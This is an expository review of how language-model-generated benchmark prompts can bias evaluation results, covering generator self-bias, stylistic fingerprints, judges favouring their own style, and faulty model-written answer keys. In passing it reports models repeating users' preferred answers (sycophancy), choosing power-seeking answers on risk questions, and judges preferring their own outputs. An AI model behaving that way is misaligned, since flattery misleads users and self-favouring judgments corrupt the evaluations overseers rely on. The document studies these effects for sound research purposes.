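# Evaluation prompts written by language models: bias from the generator and how to test for it

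## How language models write test prompts, and two ways this can change scores

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. People used to write nearly all the prompts, but now a language model often writes them. It is usually a commercial model, such as a GPT or Claude model, and may be one of the models being compared. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, reports that roughly 45% of AI safety benchmarks include model-written items, based on a public database called SafetyPrompts.

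The choice of generator, the language model that writes the test prompts, can affect scores in two ways. A new set of prompts may be easier or harder for every evaluated model (a model whose answers are scored), which changes the scores but not the ranking. The prompts may also suit some evaluated models better than others, which could change the ranking. Knowing what the generator decides helps to tell these effects apart. Below, a family is a group of models from the same developer or line, such as all GPT models.

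### From a task description to a score

Most pipelines go through the same steps, though the details vary a lot:

1. A researcher writes a task description: the skill or behaviour to test, sometimes with a few example items.
2. The researcher or the generator splits the task into topics or attributes (school subjects, kinds of user, colours and materials for an image prompt), so that the prompts do not all come out alike.
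3. The generator writes the prompts, often dozens in one call.
4. A filter removes duplicates, broken items and items that a model rates as poor.
5. If the questions have right answers, a person or a model supplies the answer key, meaning the answers that count as correct. If the answers are open-ended, a judge (a model or an automatic metric) scores them.
6. The evaluated models respond to the prompts, and the benchmark reports a score for each.

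*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchMaker, a pipeline in which a single model does nearly all of this work from only a task description. The model writes a multiple-choice question, a rationale, the options and the label of the correct option, checking each part as it goes and starting over if it detects an error. It then answers the question several times. If its majority answer conflicts with the label, it compares the reasoning behind the two answers and picks one.

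BenchMaker also relies on the generator to control difficulty. Asking GPT-4o mini to write questions at a given difficulty level barely worked. On a language-understanding task, the correlation between the requested difficulty and the real one (how often a group of models got the item wrong) was 0.021. Asking it to rate finished questions gave 0.089. Measuring the share of the generator's own attempts that disagreed with the answer key worked better, with a correlation of 0.415. BenchMaker therefore uses this share to identify hard items, and feeds them back to the generator as examples for writing still harder ones. A test set that grows this way leans towards the generator's own weaknesses, which could put the generator at a disadvantage on a test it wrote.

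Generators can also choose different topics and framing for the same task description, which could affect scores. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model works out what a behaviour means, invents scenarios to elicit it, plays them out with the evaluated model and scores the result. In one experiment, the researchers kept the task (writing political queries) fixed and changed the model that invents the scenarios. GPT-5 wrote largely neutral queries, while Grok 4 wrote more "democratically charged" ones than any other model they tried. Two teams could therefore start from the same one-page description of political bias, pick different generators and end up testing different things. The experiment measured the prompts and not the scores, so it shows how the choice of generator could distort results but not by how much.

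### Why researchers use generators anyway

The most obvious reason to have language models write test prompts is cost. BenchMaker produces an item for about half a cent in about 23 seconds. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, spent $3,330 on 1,001 pairs of true and false claims about recent novels, or a little over $3 a pair, and had to find people who had already read the books. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Paying people does not always produce good data either. For *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), crowdworkers earned $2.50 to $3.50 per scenario, but many scenarios contained errors, and the researchers checked and edited all of them by hand. They found it hard to collect much good data this way, and had language models write another 1,200 items.

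The other reasons concern how quickly benchmarks become less useful. Once the best models score near the top of a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, and once its questions leak into training data, a high score may reflect memorization. A generator can produce a new or harder set on demand, or a first set for a domain that has none. After only a few days of design work, Gupta and colleagues produced test suites for four behaviours and ran them on 16 models.

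Across 12 models, scores on BenchMaker's questions had a correlation of 0.967 with scores on MMLU-Pro, an established benchmark of multiple-choice questions. This looks good, but a correlation that high mostly reflects the wide spread between weak and strong models, and one model could still have an unearned advantage of a few points. Yuan and colleagues also found that when they asked a model for questions without using BenchMaker's extra techniques, the questions had less varied wording and content and more faulty answers than human-written benchmarks, though they stuck more closely to the task description.

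### The 2022 model-written evaluations, and a warning from 2024

The best-known early example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Perez and colleagues had language models write questions about the behaviour of other language models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts their finding that larger models more often repeat back the answer the user seems to prefer, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026) still uses the Perez benchmark to measure how often models mirror a user's opinions.

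One part of that release, Anthropic's Advanced AI Risk dataset, holds 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as inclination to seek power. People wrote about a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking* compared the two sets by testing GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku on both. If both sets measured the same thing, a model should give the risky answer about equally often on each. GPT-3.5's rates differed by 14 percentage points on average, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. The gap was largest for power-seeking, where Haiku chose the risky answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

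Some of this has causes other than how a model phrases a question. Some model-written items had hints in the options, such as "(CORRECT)" after the right one. All of the human-written items and none of the model-written ones ended with the cue "Answer:". The post also lists power-seeking among the categories where the entire answer key was inverted. An inverted key in one half of the data would by itself turn 12% into 88%, so that extreme case probably deserves less weight than it usually gets.

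Topic also mattered. The researchers regenerated the questions with a newer model and reduced the gap to 2 or 3 points, but only after they extracted the topics of the human-written questions and told the model to write about those.

Karpinska and colleagues raised the possibility of favouritism in 2024, in an appendix on the problems of long-document benchmarks. They warned that if a model such as GPT-4o writes the questions and answers, the items may be flawed, or may be easier for models of the same family. In a footnote they cited a benchmark with questions and answers written by GPT-4o, on which GPT-4o achieved one of the highest scores.

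The warning is reasonable, but the footnote is weak support for it. GPT-4o was a strong model in mid-2024, and it also came first on Karpinska and colleagues' own benchmark, with 55.8% of pairs correct against 49.4% for the runner-up, Claude 3 Opus. We would expect it to score well on its own questions with or without favouritism. The same comparison on prompts from another source is missing.

### How an automatic prompt set becomes lopsided

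A prompt set can also be skewed even if the generator does not resemble any evaluated model. T2I-CompBench, for example, tests whether image-generation models attach the right attribute to the right object, as in "a red flower and a yellow vase". In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) introduced a rival benchmark, GenAI-Bench, and criticised T2I-CompBench because almost all of its prompts were generated automatically. They found that 40% of the 1,000 prompts in its texture category used the attribute "metallic".

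*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that explains part of this. ChatGPT wrote only 200 of the texture prompts. A program produced the other 800 by drawing at random from a table of eight textures and the objects that can have them, then filling in a fixed sentence. Of the table's 83 entries, 14 are metallic objects (many of them jewellery and cutlery) and only 8 are rubber ones. Drawing two entries at random puts "metallic" into about 31% of prompts, whereas equal treatment of the eight textures would give about 25%. The rest of the gap to 40% must come from somewhere else, perhaps an uneven draw or the ChatGPT prompts. Either way, much of the skew comes from how many objects the table lists for each texture, and probably nobody intended those numbers as weights.

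The prompts ChatGPT wrote had a different flaw. They included claims that no one can check against a picture. For example, Lin and colleagues quote a prompt about a butterfly whose wings signal spring, "a natural symbol of rebirth and renewal".

A surplus of metal in the prompts matters very little if every image model renders metal about as well as it renders other textures. But if one model is unusually good at metal, it gets credit for the same skill many times. Neither paper tested this for "metallic", but *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) notes that on older image benchmarks the ranking can change substantially depending on which category of prompt gets the most emphasis.

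### Level shift and interaction

A change of prompts is a level shift if it raises or lowers all evaluated models' scores alike, and an interaction if it moves some models' scores more than others'. Suppose we test two models, A and B, on generator-written prompts and on generic prompts, which are plainly worded and do not come from the generator.

| | Generic prompts | Generator-written prompts | Gain |
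|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65 | 72 | 7 |
| Model B | 66 | 68 | 2 |

On the generator's prompts A leads by 4 points. On the generic prompts B leads by 1. Both models find the generator's prompts easier, and if B's gain of 2 counts as the part they share, that part is the level shift. A's extra 5 points are the interaction. In general terms:

score = model effect + prompt-source effect + interaction + noise

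If generic prompts are the baseline and noise is zero, A's score of 72 is 65 + 2 + 5, and B's score of 68 is 66 + 2 + 0.

Treating B's gain as the shared part is a convention. We could equally start from the average gain of 4.5 and say that A gained 2.5 points more than average and B 2.5 less. The difference between the two gains is 5 either way, and that is all we can establish from the four numbers. We can't tell from them whether the generator's prompts favored A or disadvantaged B, or why. A may belong to the generator's family, or the generator may have written many questions about something A is good at. A 1-point lead on the generic prompts could also easily be noise, so a real study would need error bars before claiming that the ranking had flipped.

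Only the interaction can change a ranking. A level shift still matters when someone reads the score as an absolute number, for example when a developer may release a model only if it gives dangerous answers less than 5% of the time. An easier set of prompts can also create an interaction just because the scale has a maximum. A model that scores 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points, while one that scores 60 can gain up to 40.

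In the 2022 evaluations, the average gap between results on human-written and model-written questions was 14 points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The gaps would have been equal if the switch to model-written questions had moved both models by the same amount in every category, so this looks like a real interaction between the source of the questions and the model tested. An early internal version of Claude generated the questions, so the model from the generator's own family moved further. It would be a stretch to call this self-bias (the advantage a model has on tests that it wrote or judged itself), because the comparison covers only two models, the questions measure stated inclinations and have no correct answers, and the model-written questions made Haiku look worse in the most extreme category.

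### What counts as a generic prompt

Generic prompts are either written by a person, produced by a template, or taken from real use. Each kind removes a different part of the generator's influence.

Switching to human-written prompts changes the topics, wording, length, format and often the answer key all at once. This makes them a good check on whether the generator's prompts behave differently, but a poor guide to the cause. Human-written prompts are also not necessarily better. When GPT-4o mini graded the Advanced AI Risk questions for quality in the 2024 re-examination, the human-written ones averaged 7.2 out of 10 and the model-written ones 8.1. A model's grade is limited evidence, but the researchers' own spot checks agreed with it. Models also increasingly help write prompts that are called human-written. The two graphic designers who wrote GenAI-Bench's prompts brainstormed variants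 with ChatGPT, and about 30% of the pairs in Karpinska and colleagues' benchmark include one claim that a model wrote. If the model that helped is also the generator under test, the human-written prompts are less useful as a control.

A template is a fixed sentence with slots, such as "a {adjective} {noun} and a {adjective} {noun}". A researcher can fill the slots with topics and attributes from the generator's own prompts, which changes the wording but keeps the content the same. If A's advantage disappears, the wording was the likely cause. If it remains, the cause is more likely to be the choice of topics. The drawbacks are that the sentences are stilted and unlike anything a user would type, and that the list used to fill the slots can be lopsided too, as the metallic prompts show.

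Prompts from real use, which people typed into a product, are the right comparison for finding which model will serve users better, because they have the real mix of topics, typos and incomplete requests. They are also the messiest prompts. *GenAI-Bench* (2024), the follow-up paper to the benchmark of that name, reports that Pick-a-Pic, a collection of image prompts from web users, includes requests for sexual images of celebrities. Lin and colleagues had earlier filtered Pick-a-Pic's test set by hand and kept 100 examples. Real prompts seldom come with an answer key, so a judge usually has to score the answers, which may add another source of bias.

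The three controls can therefore give different results even when none of them is wrong. Suppose A keeps its lead on templated versions of the generator's prompts but loses it on real prompts. The most likely explanation is that the generator chose topics that suit A and that users seldom ask about, in which case rewording the prompts would not fix the problem.

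## Recognisable style in model-written text, and how it could help some models

A generator can favour some evaluated models only if its prompts differ consistently from those another writer would produce. Researchers have looked for such differences by training classifiers to tell which model wrote a text, and have found them to be large and hard to remove. There is much less evidence on whether these differences raise any model's score.

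### Telling which model wrote a text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the other 1,000. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Telling apart four sizes of Qwen2.5 was harder (59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing), so models in one family share much of their style.

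To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on what was left.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
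| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice provides most of the signal for identifying which model wrote a text. GPT-4o often uses "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often uses "according to" and "based on". But these are habits in how the models answer questions, and few exam questions begin with "certainly" or contain bullet points. Most exam questions are also short, so a classifier would probably do worse on test prompts than on answers.

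The paraphrase result also needs some care, because the classifier was trained on paraphrases. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) trained theirs only on original texts, by people and six older models, and then tested it on paraphrases. After one rewrite by ChatGPT, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.77 to 0.33, and it attributed most of the rewritten texts to ChatGPT. The two results are compatible if the most obvious style is that of the last model to rewrite a text, but a classifier trained on paraphrases can still detect traces of the original author. Having a second model reword a generator's prompts therefore replaces one recognisable style with another.

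Newer models are still easy to tell apart. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) compared one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. A simple classifier correctly identified which model had written an answer 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was still 55.9% after every answer was fully paraphrased and stripped of formatting, capitals and punctuation.

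The strongest current models can identify the source of a text without a purpose-built classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the model behind each of a set of stories, news articles and op-eds written by 34 models, without giving it a list of candidates. It named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 20% of those from eight other developers.

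Style here includes the topics a model writes about. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that model families differ in their topics when nobody sets one. For example, Qwen models lean towards multiple-choice exam questions, and DeepSeek models write almost no fiction or other creative text, though the other families favour it. A classifier identified the family from such output 80.4% of the time, and the exact model 49.6% of the time. A generator given only a one-line task description has similar freedom over its topics.

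### Captions, and the images made from them

In image benchmarks, a model turns the prompt into a picture before anything is scored, and much of the prompt-writing model's style may be lost in that step. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o describe the same 10,000 images at three levels of detail. A text classifier identified which model had written a caption 99.7% of the time. The researchers then gave the captions to image-generation models as prompts and trained an image classifier to identify the caption's model from the picture. Its best accuracy was 49.85%, on pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, where guessing would give 33.3%. The same kind of classifier reached 76.7% at telling natural-image datasets apart, so it could detect differences between sets of images when they were there.

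The signal in the captions came from their content as well as their phrasing. When Tao and colleagues reduced each caption to keywords, the text classifier was still right 92.9% of the time, so the three models' captions contained different details. The components that turn a prompt into numbers for the image model preserved nearly all of the signal, but it faded while the model was producing the picture. For example, a caption might specify a high camera angle, but the picture would show the scene at eye level.

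This suggests that a generator's verbal habits can affect rankings less in image benchmarks than in text benchmarks, because most of them don't appear in the picture. This is an inference, as Tao and colleagues did not score any image model on a benchmark. It may not hold for benchmarks of prompt-following, which penalise models for losing this kind of detail. Gemini's captions averaged 5.2 basic colour words and GPT-4o's 2.1, so prompts in Gemini's style would give every image model more chances to fail. As with the metallic prompts, this would affect the ranking only if some image models followed such details better than others.

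The image models in the study (three versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-schnell) are also old. A model that follows prompts more closely should reproduce more of the caption writer's choices in its images. Some image models, such as DALL-E 3, were trained on model-written captions and might do better on prompts that resemble them, but the study did not test this.

### Three routes from style to score

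A recognisable style could affect scores in at least three ways:

1. A model may process text in its own style more easily, and therefore answer more accurately. Experiments have shown the easier processing, using answers as the text. The gain in accuracy on test prompts is conjecture.
2. A judge may favour answers in a style close to its own. Experiments have shown this for judges. That the style of the *prompt* can trigger it is conjecture.
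3. A model trained on the generator's outputs may share its habits, and with them any advantage the generator has. Experiments have shown that the habits carry over. The advantage is conjecture.

### Familiar phrasing

The best evidence on how models process their own text comes from *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026). G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B answer the same 20 prompts, then gave each model all five sets of answers to read. They measured the model's entropy, its uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word), at every point in the text. Each model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's.

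For Llama, this held even when the text was in the user's turn, where a test prompt would go. The gap for the largest models was 0.1 to 0.4 nats; for comparison, a fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.69 nats. There was essentially no gap for models with about 2 billion parameters, or for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

So a model's own text does differ from other text, and the difference can appear in the relevant part of the conversation. But the texts were answers, not questions, and lower entropy doesn't imply higher accuracy, since a model can be confident in a wrong answer. Still, *FamiCom* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Gonen and colleagues that found a correlation between how predictable a prompt is to a model and how well the model performs on it. This correlation is across prompts, which may differ in other ways too.

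Part of this familiarity is common to all models. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024), answers by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were much more predictable to Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B than answers by people. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that personal stories were more predictable even to GPT-2, a small and very old model, after GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or Gemini 3.1 Pro had rewritten them. If predictable prompts do help, much of the help would go to every evaluated model, which is a level shift. Only the extra familiarity that G. and Lindsey measured could favour the generator.

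The closest evidence on accuracy comes from *CoT-X* (2025), in which one model answered using reasoning that another had written out. Among variants of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, this worked better when both models came from the same family. However, the result may not carry over to test questions because, unlike written-out reasoning, they don't contain much of the solution.

Prompts tuned to raise one model's accuracy have mixed effects on other models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned for one model raised another model's average accuracy in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), tuned prompts lowered other models' accuracy by 1.4% on average, and about 90% of individual answers stayed the same. Tuned prompts should suit a particular model better than wording that merely resembles its own, so such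 wording would probably have a smaller effect.

### Judges that favour a familiar style

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether a judge favours models that learned from its own writing. They trained copies of Mistral 7B on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, and compared the copies in pairs, using the same three models as judges. Their score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student (the copy trained on its answers) exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student. If each judge prefers its own student 60% of the time and the other judge prefers that student 40% of the time, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

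The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. It measures only disagreement between judges, so two judges with the same preferences would also score zero, even if those preferences are unfair.

The bias doesn't seem to require a judge that can name the author. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to pick out their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as chance, although a small trained classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time. Similarly, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B's own text was much more predictable to it than other text, but that this predictability had little to do with whether the model claimed to have written a text. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, Li and colleagues had another model neutralise the style of the answers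 while keeping their content. The score for the GPT and Gemini pair dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to account for about half of the original score.

Judges' preference for their own answers may be difficult to remove completely. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced this preference, but that it recovered when they neutralised the style more completely. Some of the preference may also be justified. On questions with known answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of it matched answers that really were better. The harmful part persisted mostly on questions that the judge answered badly.

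All of this evidence concerns who scores the answers. *Preference Leakage* had judges score answers to existing benchmark questions, so it did not test the effect of who writes the prompts. A generator's style could reach the judge through the prompts only if the evaluated models copied it into their answers, and they may not copy it much. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), GPT-4.1 reworded 30 prompts, and 42 models answered both versions. The average similarity between a model's answers was 0.821 for the same prompt and 0.781 across rewordings. When one model both writes the prompts and judges the answers, any advantage it gets may therefore come mainly from the judging.

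### Why another developer's model may benefit

*Preference Leakage* is still useful for thinking about prompt writers, because it sets out three ways in which two models can be related. Li and colleagues varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: one model learned from the other's outputs, or started as a copy of it | 19.3% to 22.3% |
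| Same family, close versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, one Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers, and a second was trained on the first model's answers. The judge still favoured the second model, nearly as strongly as if the judge had written its training data. Inheritance therefore mattered more than belonging to the same family, at least in this one pair of judges.

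The same three relations can hold between a generator and an evaluated model, and inheritance often occurs between models from different companies. Sun and colleagues showed that training can pass on a style directly. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

Something similar may have happened with commercial models. Desai and colleagues found that the three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. A detector may default to a well-known name when a text comes from an unfamiliar model, and Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases where detectors attributed open models' texts to Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 look like exceptions,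 because they share specific traits with Claude, such as its dry wit, that were much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM models. This fits Anthropic's reports that both companies trained models on Claude's outputs.

So if Claude wrote a benchmark, Kimi K3 might share any advantage Claude gets. A study that compared Claude with "all other developers" would then put Kimi K3 in the wrong group and underestimate the bias. But student models inherit only part of their teachers' style, since Modarres and colleagues could still tell students from teachers with accuracies of 75%, 78% and 99.6% for three pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

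### Why a recognisable style need not move scores

A classifier's accuracy depends on how consistent a difference is, not on how much it affects scores. If a generator ended every question with two blank spaces, a classifier could identify its questions every time, but the evaluated models' scores probably wouldn't change. A generator could also have no recognisable style and still choose topics that favour models from its own family.

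Wording can change scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that paraphrasing only the wrong options in an easy science test lowered accuracy by about 12% to 13% for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Because the drop was nearly the same for all three, it barely changed how the models compared. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that paraphrasing benchmark questions exposed weaknesses but largely preserved the ranking, though one model could still have gained slightly.

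Two studies looked for favouritism more directly and found none. *ProMQA* (2024) is a benchmark of questions about recordings of people carrying out procedures. It varied which model wrote the questions and which answered them, while people checked the questions and scored the answers. Models did not score higher on their own questions. This may be because models wrote the questions from text alone but also had images when answering.

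CAB is a set of 407 questions meant to draw out bias about sex, race and religion. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reported no significant difference between same-family and cross-family results on CAB. GPT-5 mini wrote all the questions, and the "families" were those of six other models, whose biased answers decided which questions to keep and refine. The result therefore shows that questions tuned against one family's weaknesses also work on others. GPT-5 was among the least biased models in the results, but the study can't show whether GPT-5 mini's writing helped it, because no second model wrote a comparable set.

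## Comparisons with human-written benchmarks: topic, wording and answer key

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group that built BenchMaker, measured how much a generator gains on its own test. Seven models wrote tests, and the researchers compared the results with those from human-written benchmarks of the same skills. The models generally did better on their own tests than the human-written benchmarks would predict. The researchers then tried to separate the effects of the generator's wording, its choice of questions and its answer key. The answer key had by far the largest effect, so much of the result may not carry over to prompts without one.

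### How Silencer measures self-bias

Raw scores from two tests are hard to compare, because one test may simply be harder. Yuan and colleagues therefore use relative performance, meaning a model's score divided by the mean score of a set of reference models on the same test. A model's self-bias is the amount by which its relative performance rises from the human-written benchmark to its own test:

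self-bias = relative performance on own test − relative performance on human benchmark

Suppose a model scores 60% on the test it wrote and 55% on the human benchmark, and the reference models average 50% on both. The model's relative performance is 60/50 = 1.20 on its own test and 55/50 = 1.10 on the human benchmark, so its self-bias is 1.20 − 1.10 = 0.10.

The seven generators were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each used BenchMaker to write multiple-choice tests of mathematics and language understanding, with 50 questions per sub-task (such as algebra). All seven took every test and also served as the reference models. The human-written counterparts were MATH (a set of competition problems) and MMLU-Pro. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average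 60%, these are advantages of about 6 and 3.5 points respectively, enough to reorder models of similar ability.

Because the same seven models were generators and references, their relative performances on any one test must average 1, so one model can gain only if others lose. When a generator gained 0.103 on its own mathematics test, the other six lost about 0.017 each on average. The measure therefore captures how much a generator's test favors some models over others, but leaves out most of any change in scores shared by all seven.

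Relative performance can still suggest bias for or against a single model when a test is simply easier for every model. Suppose an easier test adds 20 points to every score, which raises the reference mean from 50% to 70%. A strong model goes from 60% to 80%, and its relative performance falls from 1.20 to 1.14. A weak model goes from 40% to 60%, and its relative performance rises from 0.80 to 0.86, although the test favoured neither model. These errors cancel in the average over all seven generators if their tests are about equally easy, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single model's figure.

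### Separating the three parts

Yuan and colleagues then ran three experiments. In each, the evaluated model supplied one part of the test, and the rest came from people or, as a substitute, OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Part measured | Source of the questions | Source of the wording | Source of the key | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | People | Evaluated model | People | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
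| Choice of questions | Evaluated model | o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Answer key | People | People | Evaluated model | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Total self-bias | Evaluated model | Evaluated model | Evaluated model | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

The parts add up to more than the total self-bias, at 0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics and 0.068 against 0.058 in language understanding. The published percentages for mathematics (67% for the key, 18% for the choice of questions and 15% for wording) are shares of the sum, 0.137. As a share of the total self-bias, 0.103, the key alone would be 89%. Neither 67% nor 89% is a true share, because the effects overlap. For example, a generator that picks questions it is good at will make fewer mistakes in the key, so it has fewer mistakes to benefit from. Models probably also make more mistakes when they label hard human-written problems than when they label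 their own, which would inflate the figure for the key.

The small effect of wording fits the evidence that a recognisable style doesn't necessarily change scores. The true effect may be even smaller. Yuan and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, but a rough calculation suggests that with 350 mathematics questions and seven models, chance alone could move such an average by 0.01 to 0.02, or somewhat less for wording, because both versions of the test contain the same questions. The choice of questions could therefore have no real effect in mathematics, and both of the small parts could be noise in language understanding, but chance can't plausibly explain the figure of 0.0921.

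The three experiments leave out BenchMaker's step for finding hard questions, a step that should put the generator at a disadvantage. In the same set of experiments, AttrPrompt, a simpler method without this step, showed higher self-bias than BenchMaker in mathematics (0.143 against 0.121) and language understanding (0.115 against 0.080), but about the same in commonsense reasoning. This is weak evidence that the step reduces self-bias, because AttrPrompt also lacks BenchMaker's checks on the answer key.

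*AutoCodeBench* (2025) describes a coding benchmark written entirely by DeepSeek models and examines how its filters affected different model families. Removing easy problems hurt a small Qwen model more than it hurt DeepSeek's models. A second filter, which used DeepSeek-R1 as a critic, helped DeepSeek-R1, but also helped o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3. The researchers concluded that the pipeline may favour DeepSeek, but only minimally.

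### Why a model does well on its own key

Answer keys written by models contain mistakes. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 BenchMaker questions by hand and found three with the wrong option marked as correct and three with no correct option. A model that takes its own test tends to repeat its mistakes, so its wrong answers match the key and are scored as correct.

Suppose 10 answers in a 100-question key are wrong. The generator repeats 8 of those mistakes and gets 8 points for them. A better model answers all 10 questions correctly and gets no points for them, so it would need to beat the generator by more than 8 points on the other 90 questions to score higher overall.

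Yuan and colleagues also prove that this effect can't be negative on average. Take a group of T models, and let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. The chance that model i matches a key written by model j is the sum of p_i(y) × p_j(y) over all answers. Averaging this over models that use their own keys, and subtracting the average over all pairs of models, gives

(1 / 2T²) × the sum over all i, j and y of [p_i(y) − p_j(y)]²

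A sum of squares can't be negative, and this one grows as the models' answers diverge. Suppose a question has two options, and model A picks the first 90% of the time while model B picks it 40% of the time. A matches its own key 82% of the time and B matches its own 52% of the time, for an average of 67%. They match each other's keys only 42% of the time. These numbers are the same whichever option is correct.

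The result holds for the group's average but may fail for an individual model. If a rival always picked the second option, B, which is unsure of its answer, would match it 60% of the time, more often than B matches itself. The proof also assumes that a model writes its answer key the same way it takes the test, whereas BenchMaker has the model check its labels first.

This undermines an argument in the earlier BenchMaker paper, where Yuan and colleagues derived a formula in which faulty questions don't affect how confident we can be in a ranking. The derivation assumes that the two models being compared are equally likely to get credit on the faulty questions, which is probably false if one of them wrote the answer key.

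A faulty key can help other models too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The researchers then marked all the models against one model's answers. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate models. So a generator's key probably also favours models from its own family and penalises any model more accurate than the generator.

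If mistakes in the answer key are the main cause of self-bias, stronger generators should have less of it. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study in which smaller models, but not larger ones, were biased towards data they had generated. Among Silencer's seven generators, however, lower accuracy was only weakly correlated with higher self-bias (0.343). Today's models make far fewer mistakes on questions like those in MATH, so repeating the experiment would probably show a smaller effect. But researchers now need harder questions to tell the best models apart, and a generator's answer key may be just as unreliable on those.

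### A stand-in for people, and a leaked baseline

The figure for the choice of questions is the least reliable of the three because o3-mini reworded the generators' questions and supplied the answer key, both of which people should do under the definition. The reworded questions probably carried o3-mini's own style. Any mistakes in its key would raise the scores of models that make the same mistakes, perhaps including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which come from the same company. The true effect of question choice could be larger or smaller than 0.0247.

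Contamination is another problem, because some of the models had probably seen the human-written benchmarks during training. This raises a model's score on the human benchmark, which makes its own self-bias look too small and, because the measure is relative, makes the other models' self-bias look too large. Consistent with this, some of the seven models had lower relative performance on most or all of the model-written tests than on the human benchmark.

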